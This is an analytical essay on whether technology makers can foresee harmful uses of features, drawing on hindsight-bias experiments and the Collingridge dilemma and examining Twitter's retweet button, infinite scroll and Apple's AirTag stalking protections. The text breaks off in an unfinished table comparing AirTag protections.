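# Can developers foresee harmful uses of the features they ship?

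## What it means to foresee a harmful use

Foreseeing a harmful use of a product means describing it before the product reaches its users, clearly enough that someone could act on the description. Companies that make software and artificial intelligence (AI) face this task whenever they release a feature, which is a distinct function such as a share button, a voice mode or image editing. Some harmful uses are obvious from the start. Others are emergent uses, which the designers did not intend and which appear only once many people have the feature. People disagree about how many emergent uses anyone could have predicted. If developers can foresee most harms, careful review before release is very valuable, but if they mostly can't, they would do better to spend the money on detecting harm early and undoing it.

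Developers can use several procedures to look ahead, including constructive technology assessment (bringing users and critics into the design process early), the premortem (a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why) and red teaming (people or programs try to make a system cause harm before others do). To judge any of these, we need to know what people expected before the outcome, and people rarely record that. After a scandal, a company has its staff's memories, some emails and perhaps an old article by a critic, but everyone who reviews this material already knows what happened.

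### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes, which for the campaign were a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. The Before group read only the passage. Each of four After groups also read a sentence giving a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four were told something false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been.

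The Before group, who were not told an outcome, gave a British victory a 33.8% probability. Students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False reports also raised estimates. The estimated probability of a Gurka victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who believed it had happened. Fischhoff tested four events, two of them twice with different students. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

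Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students read that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who did not know the outcome rated the importance of this fact 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78. An old memo about a product can likewise seem more important after an accident.

Two further experiments more closely resemble outsiders judging a company. In one, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points above those of people who had not known it. In the other, 94 students guessed other students' answers, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, found a similar bias in people's memory of their own predictions.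 Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, and weeks or months later asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

The effect is well known, but its size is uncertain. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 people, succeeded, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome; pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The third attempt also failed, but its published summary matches the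 Brazilian one almost word for word, so the two may share a sample. However, Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings, and adds that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias is probably real, but strong with some material and faint with other material. That is enough reason to trust a document dated before a launch far more than anyone's memory of what was obvious.

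### What "they should have known" runs together

In a negligence case, a court must judge a precaution by what the defendant should have known before the injury. Kamin and Rachlinski tested how well people do this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a recorded story about the city of Duluth, which had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter to raise it if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. On those figures, the operator is worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeds 10%.

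Some students heard the story as a planning hearing held before any flood, and 6 of 25 (24%) would have hired the operator. Others heard it as a trial in which the city had hired nobody and was being sued by a bakery that the river had flooded. Of these, 29 of 51 (57%) decided that the city should have hired an operator. About half of the trial group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways events might have gone. The warning made little difference, with 56% of those who heard it blaming the city, compared with 58% of those who did not. The sample was small, the students decided alone where a jury would deliberate, and people may be more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a hearing. Kamin and Rachlinski also allow that the planning group could be the one in error, because people may underrate the risk of something that has not happened yet.

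Nobody in the Duluth story was ignorant of the danger, though. A city commission had raised the possibility of a flood before the decision, and the argument was over how likely one was. So a juror who concludes that the city "should have known" is really saying that it should have put the probability higher. The phrase hides at least four separate questions:

1. Did anyone describe the harm before launch?
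2. Did the people who made the decision give it weight?
3. Did it change the design?
4. Did the change work?

The remedy depends on which step failed. If no one described the harm, the developer needs better ways of looking for harms, or different people to look. If someone described it but the decision-makers dismissed it, more brainstorming won't help. Either they honestly misjudged the odds, or the problem lies in who has authority and what the company rewards. A team can also take a warning seriously but leave the design alone because the fix is too expensive. If the team changed the design and the harm happened anyway, the engineering failed even though the team had foreseen the harm.

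Who gave the description and how precise it was also matter. A critic's article that never reached the design team shows that a person could have foreseen the harm, which is weaker than showing that the team did. "People will abuse this" hardly counts as a description, because it is too vague for an engineer to design a safeguard from it.

### Why makers miss consequences

The sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" gives the standard account of why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) groups the causes into three. The first is ignorance, when the situation is too complex or the actor does not even know what there is to find out. The second is error, such as misreading a situation or assuming that what worked last time will work again. The third, which Merton called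 the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting the immediate result so much that one does not consider what else the action may cause. More care can reduce error, and a reviewer with no stake in the launch can consider some of the effects that an eager team overlooks, but ignorance is harder to address.

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980, saw the difficulty as one of timing. The best-known short version of his argument, called the Collingridge dilemma, begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that to avoid a harm, someone must know that the technology causes or will cause it while the technology can still be changed,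 and these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered the motor car, but no one could predict what it would do to the air or to social life. Today everyone knows these effects, but changing the car would also mean changing the other technologies that have grown up around it.

Collingridge concluded that developers should stop relying on prediction and make decisions whose mistakes they can notice quickly and correct easily, at little expense. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that writers who cite the dilemma tend to neglect much of his other advice, which includes keeping several technical options open, building systems that still perform well despite errors, and making experts less dogmatic.

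Croy objects that Collingridge's argument requires the kind of prediction Collingridge had declared impossible. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and to decide how much to spend on it, a developer needs some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Croy's answer is that prediction is possible to different degrees. The car of 1908 may have been truly new, but a forecaster in 1990 could say a good deal about the electric car because people had long experience with similar vehicles. Croy seems to be right about software features, since a new way of sharing posts or editing pictures usually resembles existing features whose abuses are known. The other half of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is widely used, is also milder for software features than it was for cars. A company can in principle switch a feature off overnight, although users' habits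 and the company's income can make it very reluctant to.

### The dispute over "unintended consequences"

Parvin and Pollock think that claims of ignorance excuse makers too easily. In a story they tell, a composite of their own encounters, a scholar meets an enthusiast for "smart city" traffic control who admires a central system that could clear the road for ambulances. The scholar raises mass surveillance, the danger that one breakdown or hack could spread across a whole city, the environmental harm of all the sensors, and the long wait that patients would still face at the hospital. The enthusiast ends the discussion by replying that there are always unintended consequences.

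A consequence can be unintended and still be anticipated. Merton wrote about *unanticipated* consequences, but later writers used *unintended* as though it meant the same thing, a shift that the policy analyst Frank de Zwart traced in 2015. Treating the words as synonyms obscures the harm that people expect, do not want, and accept anyway. *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (Andrews, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness and tells the patient not to drive. The doctor does not intend the drowsiness but fully expects it.

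*Addressing Harms* (2024), from a task force of the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, calls many harms "willfully unforeseen". Companies reward staff for writing code and benefiting their own product, universities reward publications and grants, and neither gives people much reason to ask what could go wrong. The people who build a technology also tend to work far from the people it affects, who can often see the harm easily.

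This account of incentives is convincing, but it offers little evidence about any particular product. The smart-city conversation is a composite, and the task force cites mortgage software, hiring software and social media without showing who warned whom, or when. Documents from each case are needed to establish whether a maker ignored a warning.

Defenders of makers can also point to harms that depend on scale and setting. Andrews cites a hospital system for entering doctors' orders by computer, which was meant to reduce medical error. Patient deaths rose after its introduction because it did not perform in a working hospital as its designers had anticipated. The CCC task force gives the example of self-driving cars, which may use less energy per mile and still raise total emissions if people respond by travelling more. No test of a single car would reveal that. Yet researchers had described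 this effect in print by 2019, when few people had ever ridden in such a car. They could not predict how large the effect would be, but they could say what kind of effect to watch for, and a developer who cites scale as an excuse may have been able to do the same.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Critics have an advantage in disputes about whether a harm was foreseeable. The scholar in the coffee shop named several problems within a minute, and if two of them came true, people would remember only those two. A fair judgment of the scholar's foresight has to count the warnings that didn't come true as well.

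Take an invented case. Before a launch, a review team lists 40 harms that a feature might cause. Over the next two years 8 of them happen, and so do 4 that the team never listed. The team has 8 hits, 4 misses and 32 false alarms. It caught 8 of the 12 harms that occurred, or 67%, but only 8 of its 40 warnings, or 20%, came true. Either figure alone is easy to improve by cheating. Here is the same feature, with the same 12 harms, under three different reviews:

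| Review | Warnings | Hits | Misses | Harms caught | Warnings that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious list | 5 | 4 | 8 | 33% | 80% |
| The team's list | 40 | 8 | 4 | 67% | 20% |
| Everything imaginable | 400 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 3% |

The 400-item list includes every harm but is close to useless. If each warning takes two working days to look into, the list takes 800 days, which no team with a launch date has. The team's own list takes 80 days, 64 of them spent on harms that never occur. The five-item list takes only ten days but misses two thirds of the harms, which then reach the public.

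How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much a precaution costs and how much damage it prevents. Suppose each precaution costs $100,000 and prevents $1,000,000 of damage when the warning is correct, as in the Duluth story. Acting on all 40 warnings then costs $4 million and saves $8 million, even though four out of five are wrong. Acting on all 400 costs $40 million and saves $12 million. Real harms differ enormously in size, and a small chance of a catastrophe can justify a precaution that the same chance of a nuisance would not. Andrews notes that tools that wait for evidence of harm are less likely to waste resources on insignificant concerns, but calls them "morally and intellectually unsatisfying".

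Real cases are harder to score than invented ones. If a team fixes the design in response to a warning and the harm never occurs, the warning looks like a false alarm, so scorers need to check whether the design changed. A vague warning, such as "users may misuse the feature", can look like a correct prediction because it matches almost any later scandal, and the scorer already knows about the scandal. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the American surprise at Pearl Harbor, as saying that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". It helps to write down before launch what would count as each harm occurring. Even then, harms that no one reports aren't counted, so a review appears to have missed fewer harms and raised more false alarms than it did.

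## Twitter's retweet button and infinite scroll

The retweet button and infinite scroll are probably the best-known regretted designs, meaning features that their makers later said publicly had caused unexpected harm. Both saved users a small effort, since the button made it easier to share someone else's post and infinite scroll loaded the next page automatically. We can check the makers' later memories against company blog posts and public comments written when the designs were new.

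### From copying and pasting to two clicks

Twitter's users invented retweeting before the company built a feature for it. They copied another person's post into a new one, named the author and marked it as a retweet. In August 2009, Twitter announced that it would build a retweet button. It called the manual method "a bit cumbersome" and said it wanted "more efficient dissemination of information" (Twitter, 2009).

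In November, as the button was reaching more users, the chief executive, Evan Williams, defended its design on his blog, Evhead (2009). He complained that people shortened manual retweets to fit the character limit, which could misrepresent the author, and that spammers faked them to make well-known people seem to promote things they had never mentioned. Readers also saw the same post five times if five people passed it on, and some users retweeted far too much. The button let users pass on the original post unaltered in two clicks, under its author's name and picture. Readers saw each post only once and could switch off any one person's retweets. Williams expected people to retweet more because the button made it easier.

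The designers had therefore thought about misuse, and they had a real fix for faked retweets, since nobody could edit a post shared with the button. But the problems Williams listed mostly affected readers with messy timelines or authors whose words had been garbled. He did not discuss what happens to people whose posts suddenly reach thousands of hostile strangers, or to people attacked in a popular post.

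The critics of 2009 did not raise this either, at least in the best-documented complaints. In *Twitter Re-Design*, a message to a mailing list, the researcher danah boyd (2009) objected that the button did not support many of the ways people already retweeted. SiliconANGLE (2009) complained that users could no longer edit a retweet or see the chain of people who had passed it on. Williams had conceded that many people wanted to add a comment, and said Twitter might allow it later. Twitter did so in 2015, and would have done so sooner if it had listened to its critics in 2009. Jason Goldman, who was head of product when the team built the button, told BuzzFeed News in 2019 that retweeting with a comment had become the biggest problem, because people used it to mock others in front of their own followers.

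### What Chris Wetherell remembered

Chris Wetherell, a developer who had built the news reader Google Reader, led the retweet team as a contractor. He told BuzzFeed News that he had hoped the button would elevate voices from underrepresented communities. The team discussed earthquakes and other emergencies in which fast news helps people, but the question of what people would be sharing came up "only two or three times". Users had previously copied and pasted posts to share them, which made them look at each post for at least a moment, and the button removed that pause. By 2019 Wetherell was comparing the launch to handing a loaded weapon to a four-year-old.

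The BBC's *Twitter's retweet inventor says idea was 'loaded weapon'* reported Wetherell as saying that no one at Twitter had foreseen the retweet button's harmful effects. The original article makes a slightly weaker claim, saying in the reporter's own words that the button changed Twitter in a way Wetherell and his colleagues "didn't anticipate". Both versions rest on one contractor's memory of conversations ten years earlier, and Wetherell could hardly have known what everyone in the company thought.

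The documents from 2009 show only that harassment played no part in the company's public reasoning. It also seems to have played no part in the trial. Twitter planned to give the button to a limited group first, to see how it worked "from a system perspective". Such a trial can find software faults but is unlikely to reveal uses that require many people to have the button. Twitter was also inclined to think well of emergent uses. Retweeting was itself one, and Williams called such behaviour one of the best things about Twitter's users and developers.

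### The Gamergate count

Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, began in August 2014. Wetherell noticed it because he had a saved Twitter search for the word "journalism", and the campaign's slogan about ethics in game journalism began to fill the results. He told BuzzFeed News that participants used retweets to coordinate attacks, and that false portrayals of their targets spread faster than the targets could respond. He said his team had built no defence against this, only "an offensive conduit". When he discussed the problem with a few engineers who worked in social media, one replied that they didn't need to think about it.

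The usual evidence for the retweet button's role is a count by Andy Baio, a technologist and blogger. In an account quoted by Daring Fireball (2014), Baio describes using a short program to capture every tweet with the hashtags #Gamergate and #NotYourShield from 21 to 23 October 2014, a total of 316,669. Silicon Republic reports that 217,384 of these (69%) were retweets and 39,622 (13%) were replies.

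Most of this traffic was retweets, but the numbers don't establish that most of it was harassment, because both sides used the hashtags. Boing Boing (2014) reported that Gamergate supporters dominated the list of most-retweeted users, but that the ten most-retweeted tweets all came from critics and satirists. Any one of the 217,384 retweets could be an attack, a defence of the victim or a joke. The count also excludes harassers who left out the hashtags.

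The Gamergate retweet percentage also lacks a comparison. BuzzFeed News wrote that the button "propelled" Gamergate, but to test that, we would need to know how much the same people would have retweeted by hand. In a random sample of tweets from the first half of 2009, before the button existed, boyd, Scott Golder and Gilad Lotan found that about 3% were retweets. The contrast is large but not very informative, because three days of an online fight differ from ordinary Twitter in many ways besides the button. Other angry hashtags from the same week would have been a better baseline. Wetherell's description of how participants worked is better evidence for the mechanism than the percentage, even though it comes from one observer.

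### A page without a bottom

Websites used to show search results and blog posts in batches, and a reader who wanted more clicked "next" or a page number. With infinite scroll, the page detects when the reader is near the bottom, fetches more items in the background and adds them underneath, so the reader never reaches an end.

Aza Raskin, an interface designer at a small company called Humanized, usually gets credit for inventing infinite scroll in 2006. The Institute of Network Cultures' *The User Condition 02*, a chronology of web interfaces, describes an earlier version that a Microsoft team built for image search in 2005. Raskin seems to have reached the idea independently while working on a news reader. In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, he explains that he thought a designer had failed whenever users had to make a choice they did not care about. He recommended the design to Twitter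 and Google as simply a better interface. He says he was "blind" to what would happen once companies had an incentive to capture people's attention.

However, supporters of infinite scroll were already arguing in 2006 that it would keep people on a site. *No more “more” pages?* (Matt, 2006), a post on the design blog Signal vs. Noise, quotes Raskin's colleague Atul Varma, who argued that a page break interrupts readers and "gives them the opportunity to leave the site", which they often take. Microsoft reported that users of its Live.com search engine looked at more results after it added a similar feature. In the abstract of a 2008 talk, *Don't Make Me Click*, Raskin wrote that "few clicks and choices means more people stay and use your site". That year, the developer Paul Irish released a plugin that let any website add infinite scroll, and advertised it as retaining users "far better".

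The makers of infinite scroll predicted its main effect, that people would stay longer, and counted it as a benefit. That was a reasonable view in 2006, because the early versions showed search results and blog posts, where a reader who stays has probably found something worth reading. Later social media feeds combined Raskin's infinite scroll with two things he had not designed, a nearly limitless supply of posts and software that picks the ones that will hold a particular person's attention.

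The post drew 64 comments, most of them about practical faults. The scrollbar jumped around, footers became unreachable, and readers could not bookmark their place. Only a few commenters came near the later criticism. Bob wrote that "the pause at the bottom of the page can be a good thing" because it makes people think about what they are looking for. Cliff Spence thought the design took away some of the user's control and suggested a link at the bottom that would extend the page on request. The link would have spared readers the page numbers and still given them a place to stop. Later social media feeds offer no such place, and BBC Science Focus' *Trapped* likens them to casinos, most of which have no windows or clocks because the owners want gamblers to stay.

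Raskin joined the discussion and replied that most of the problems people had anticipated "weren't really problems" in use, adding, "Pontification is fine, but user testing is better." That is good advice for a jumping scrollbar, which a designer will notice within a week of using the product. But adults who build software can learn very little about how an endless feed affects a child over several years by testing it themselves for a week.

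### Raskin's lifetimes

By 2018, Raskin was criticising the industry. He told the BBC's Panorama programme, in a report republished by Citi Newsroom, that a thousand engineers stand behind each phone screen trying to make it as addictive as possible. He has since given estimates of the harm that journalists often repeat. Darryl Morris' *Newsletter* (2026) credits him with an estimate that infinite scrolling wastes 200,000 human lifetimes a day. On Masters of Scale, Raskin gave "something like half a million" lifetimes a month and said he did not remember the exact number. The daily figure comes to about six million lifetimes a month, twelve times as many. Neither source explains how its figure was calculated.

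The larger number cannot be right. A lifetime of 73 years is about 640,000 hours, so 200,000 lifetimes are about 128 billion hours. Divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, that is more than 15 hours of scrolling per person per day.

It is at least possible that infinite scroll wastes half a million lifetimes a month, which works out at roughly two hours a day for each of five billion social media users. But surveys put average use at only a little over two hours, so the figure is right only if nearly all time on social media is wasted and infinite scroll is to blame for all of that waste. It looks like an estimate of total use that was mistaken for an estimate of harm.

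### Experiments on sharing and scrolling

The makers' regret is evidence of what they believe, but it doesn't show that the features cause the harm. The experimental evidence on that question is more mixed than the interviews.

The largest experiment on sharing took place on Facebook, which had introduced its own mobile share button in 2012. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, studied more than 20,000 consenting American users around the 2020 election. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw feeds with no reshared posts. They saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news by the end. Neither their political attitudes nor their polarization measurably changed.

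This result counts against the broad claim that sharing buttons make people's politics more extreme, at least within three months. It has little bearing on Wetherell's main complaint, harassment, because the experiment measured what users believed and knew, while a harassment victim is harmed by what other people see and do. The experiment also removed reshares from only some users' feeds, so it cannot show what Facebook would be like without a share button.

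Twitter tried something closer to Wetherell's idea in October 2020. For some weeks around the US election, pressing retweet opened an empty comment box, which users had to leave blank to retweet in the ordinary way. In December, Twitter reported that total sharing had fallen by 20%, but that 45% of the added comments were single-word affirmations and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. The company decided that the change had not made people more thoughtful, and restored the old button. There was no control group, and an election is an unusual time, so the 20% is only a rough estimate of the effect. Still, the extra step seems to have reduced how much people shared without making them think much harder.

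A more specific prompt did better. Earlier in 2020, Twitter had begun asking some users whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it, and it reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the question. Both results come from Twitter itself.

The evidence on endless feeds is thinner. Nobody outside the companies seems to have run a large, long experiment that changes only whether a feed ends. In *Design Frictions on Social Media*, Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) had 30 people use either an infinite feed or one that required them to react to each post before seeing the next. Those who had to react remembered the posts significantly better, but most of them found the design frustrating. Autoplay also removes a stopping point, by starting the next video automatically. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*,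 Schaffner and colleagues (2024) studied 76 American Netflix users and found that turning autoplay off significantly reduced both session length and the amount people watched per day. These studies suggest that removing a stopping point keeps people scrolling or watching, but they are too small and too short to show whether this contributes to depression or addiction.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, came closest to measuring how much of that extra time people regret. Participants who could set limits on their own future use cut it by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted to. From a model fitted to the results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If that share held worldwide, self-control problems would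 account for about 155,000 of Raskin's half a million lifetimes a month, and infinite scroll would be responsible for only part of those.

### Juries, regulators and company documents

Courts and regulators began to treat endless feeds as possibly unlawful in 2026. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube and Meta's Instagram since childhood. According to MLex (2026), K.G.M. argued that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had addicted her and worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia. The companies blamed other causes, including conflict and verbal abuse in her family. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

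The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta owing $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube $900,000, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and that they assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. The verdict was one of two within two days that ordered damages over claims of addiction and endangerment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). Raskin testified in a separate child-safety trial against Meta in New Mexico, according to the Utopias podcast episode *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?* In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the K.G.M. verdict, MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And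 Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported, and by mid-July both companies had appealed.

The jury found that the companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the dangers, so it mattered what the companies knew. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes internal documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives discussed how to attract and keep children and teenagers. These documents prove that Meta wanted young users to stay, but K.G.M.'s lawyers also asked the jury to conclude that Meta knew staying would make some of them ill, which the documents don't prove by themselves. The jurors already knew what had happened to K.G.M., and hindsight bias may have made that conclusion easier to reach.

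Some of TikTok's documents provide more direct evidence. In October 2024, NPR reported on internal material that Kentucky officials had failed to redact properly in a lawsuit. TikTok's own research had linked compulsive use to a range of mental health problems. The company had also built a tool that let users set a time limit, and measured its effect. Teenagers' use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, and TikTok kept both the tool and the endless feed.

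The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates (Article 34) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Article 35). In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that infinite scroll "rewards" users with new content and can push them into "autopilot mode". The Commission told TikTok to change the design or face a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

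Preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July, and in November the Commission turned to the software that chooses the videos. The concern, Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, is that someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image will get a long run of similar ones. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, the Commission said TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but had neither analysed them properly nor set up adequate safeguards. None of these findings is final, and TikTok can still contest the evidence, but if the Commission is right, the company failed to deal properly with risks it had already identified.

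### The four questions

The makers of the retweet button had several clues that it could be misused. In 2007 the technology writer Kathy Sierra cancelled a conference appearance and stopped blogging after anonymous death threats, and the case was widely discussed in Silicon Valley. In 2008 another technology writer, Ariel Waldman, publicly complained that Twitter would not act against a user who was harassing her. Twitter's managers answered her in public, so the company knew a year before it introduced the button that people used its service to harass others. Users were already retweeting by hand, so the team could also have collected a few thousand manual retweets and looked for cruel ones.

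Twitter's developers could have predicted in 2009 that people would use the retweet button to spread attacks on a person faster than that person could answer, though nobody could have predicted Gamergate itself. That prediction was specific enough to design safeguards around. For instance, Twitter could have let users switch off retweets of their own posts when a mob formed, or slowed down posts that were spreading unusually fast.

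How well developers could foresee the harms of infinite scroll depends on which launch we mean. Raskin's company put it in a news reader in 2006. The companies that later built it into social media feeds had much more information to base predictions on.

| Question | Retweet button, 2009 | Infinite scroll, 2006 | Endless social media feeds, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the harm described before launch? | Spam and noise were; coordinated harassment does not appear in Twitter's public reasoning | Longer visits were, as a benefit; a few early commenters defended the pause | Longer visits were well known; some health risks appear in companies' later research |
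| Was it given weight? | Spam and noise were | Very little | As a source of growth, yes; as a harm, too little, according to the K.G.M. jury and the Commission |
| Did it change the design? | Yes, for spam and noise | Raskin added dates as landmarks, which helped with navigation only | TikTok added time limits and kept the feed |
| Did the change work? | It stopped faked retweets made with the button; it did nothing about mobs | It was not aimed at overuse | Teenagers' use fell by about a minute and a half a day |

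Wetherell's team seems not to have foreseen the abuse, and a better search for harms might have helped. Someone who had been harassed online would probably have raised the problem in the first meeting. But a lack of foresight does not explain what happened from 2014, when Wetherell described the problem to other engineers and one of them dismissed it. Advertisers liked that retweets carried their posts to a larger audience for free, and Wetherell told BuzzFeed News that brands would be less interested in a platform without the button. He did not want to abolish it either, because people with large audiences could then charge others for access to those audiences. He suggested suspending the button for groups of users who regularly spread abuse.

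More foresight would have added little in the case of infinite scroll, because the people who chose it knew that it kept users on the site and wanted it for that reason. A reviewer who warned in 2012 that it would make users stay longer than they meant to would have been describing an effect that was already known and wanted.

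## Apple's AirTag and stalking

Apple discussed stalking when it announced the AirTag in April 2021 and had already built protections against it, whereas Twitter's public reasoning for the retweet button left out harassment. The AirTag is a $29 coin-sized tracking disc that people attach to their keys or put in a bag and then find on a map on their iPhone. Its history helps show how much a company gains by foreseeing a misuse and designing against it before launch.

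### How the AirTag finds a bag or a person

An AirTag has no internet connection, so it sends out an encrypted identifier by Bluetooth. Any Apple device within range picks up the identifier and relays the tag's location to the owner's account, as two Apple executives explained in The Loop's *The Apple AirTag interview* (2021). Almost a billion devices could do this at launch, so a tag can be located almost anywhere people go. Only the owner can read the location. The identifier also changes frequently, so that a stranger cannot follow the owner by listening for a particular tag.

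An AirTag works equally well in someone else's bag. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023), a set of experiments with AirTags and Samsung's similar SmartTags, found that a stalker could locate half of a victim's movements to within 10 metres with a one-hour delay. Following someone in real time was less practical, because even getting a position to within 100 metres usually took at least ten minutes. A one-hour delay would not stop a violent former partner from finding out where someone has moved. The results may differ in places with fewer phones.

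### The protections at launch

In its announcement of 20 April, Apple (2021) described two main protections. If an unknown tag travelled with an iPhone user, the phone would show an alert. For people without an iPhone, the tag itself would play a sound when it moved after a period away from its owner, which Apple set at three days. Anyone who found a tag could tap it with a phone for instructions on disabling it. Apple called these features an industry first.

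On 5 May, five days after the AirTag went on sale, the Washington Post published a test in which its columnist Geoffrey Fowler carried a hidden tag for a week while a colleague pretended to stalk him. According to MacRumors' *AirTag Anti-Stalking Measures 'Just Aren't Sufficient' Says Washington Post Report* (2021), the colleague received Fowler's position every few minutes to within about half a block, and his exact address when he was at home. Fowler's iPhone warned him several times, but the tag itself chirped only after three days, for 15 seconds at about the volume of a conversation, and then went silent for several hours.

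The test showed that the protections largely missed two groups of people. Android users, roughly half of Americans with a phone, got no alert and had to wait for the tag to make a sound. People who lived with their stalker might never hear that sound, because the three-day timer restarted whenever the tag came near its owner's iPhone. An Android user who lived with the stalker therefore had almost no protection.

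Kaiann Drance, Apple's vice president of iPhone marketing, told the Post that the reason for the long delay was to balance unwanted tracking against the number of alerts. People borrow keys and leave bags in other people's cars, and if tags chirped every time, people would soon ignore the sound.

### Whom Apple consulted

iDrop News' *Domestic Violence Advocates Fear AirTags Don’t Offer Enough Protection* reports that the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an American nonprofit, had previously consulted for Apple but had no part in developing the AirTag. Around the launch, its staff described both gaps to Fast Company magazine. Corbin Streett, an NNEDV technology specialist, said Apple had been thinking of a stranger in the street, and asked "what about when it is the person you come home to every day?" Streett was criticising Apple's threat model, meaning its assumptions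 about who would misuse the tag and how.

Apple refused to tell Fast Company or the Post whether it had consulted experts on domestic violence. Ten months after the launch, Apple's *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022) said the company had worked closely with "various safety groups" and the police, but mentioned this only in connection with improvements to a product already on sale. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Post that Apple would have made different choices if it had asked even one expert in partner abuse, according to Fortune (2022).

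More direct evidence emerged from litigation. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026) reports that plaintiffs quote an internal Apple document as saying the company "should have consulted domestic abuse organizations on the unwanted tracking policy before shipping". Only the plaintiffs' quotation is public, without its context, so we do not know who wrote the sentence or when. But it is consistent with the other evidence, since as far as anyone outside the company can tell, Apple consulted no domestic violence organisation before launch.

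### Five years of changes

In June 2021, about five weeks after the AirTag went on sale, Apple shortened the time a tag must be away from its owner's phone before it can sound, from three days to a random time between 8 and 24 hours. This helped people whose stalker lived elsewhere much more than people who lived with their stalker. If every delay in that range is equally likely and the tag picks a new one each day, a tag that spends ten hours a day away from its owner's phone will be ready to sound on about one day in eight. A tag that spends seven hours a day away will never sound. The technology blog Educated Guesswork also doubted that the sound would be much use against an abuser who is regularly nearby.

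In December 2021, Apple released Tracker Detect, an app that lets Android users scan for nearby tags. *AirGuard* (2022), a study of an alternative Android app, called Tracker Detect's features insufficient because it could not scan in the background or warn users that a tag had been following them. The app therefore helped only people who already suspected a tag. Tonya Harris, an Ohio sheriff who is suing Apple, suspected one and says the app led to a tag under the carpet of her car, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

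From November 2022, iPhone users who had received an alert could follow on-screen directions to the hidden tag. Tag owners had been able to do this since the launch, so for 18 months a stalker had a better way to find the tag than the victim did.

Automatic alerts for Android users took the longest to arrive. Apple and Google proposed a shared standard for detecting unwanted trackers in May 2023, and Google began alerting Android users to unknown AirTags that July. In May 2024 the two companies released alerts on iOS and Android for any tracker that follows the standard. In January 2026 Apple introduced a second version of the AirTag with a louder speaker.

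| Victim | Protection at launch | Protection in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
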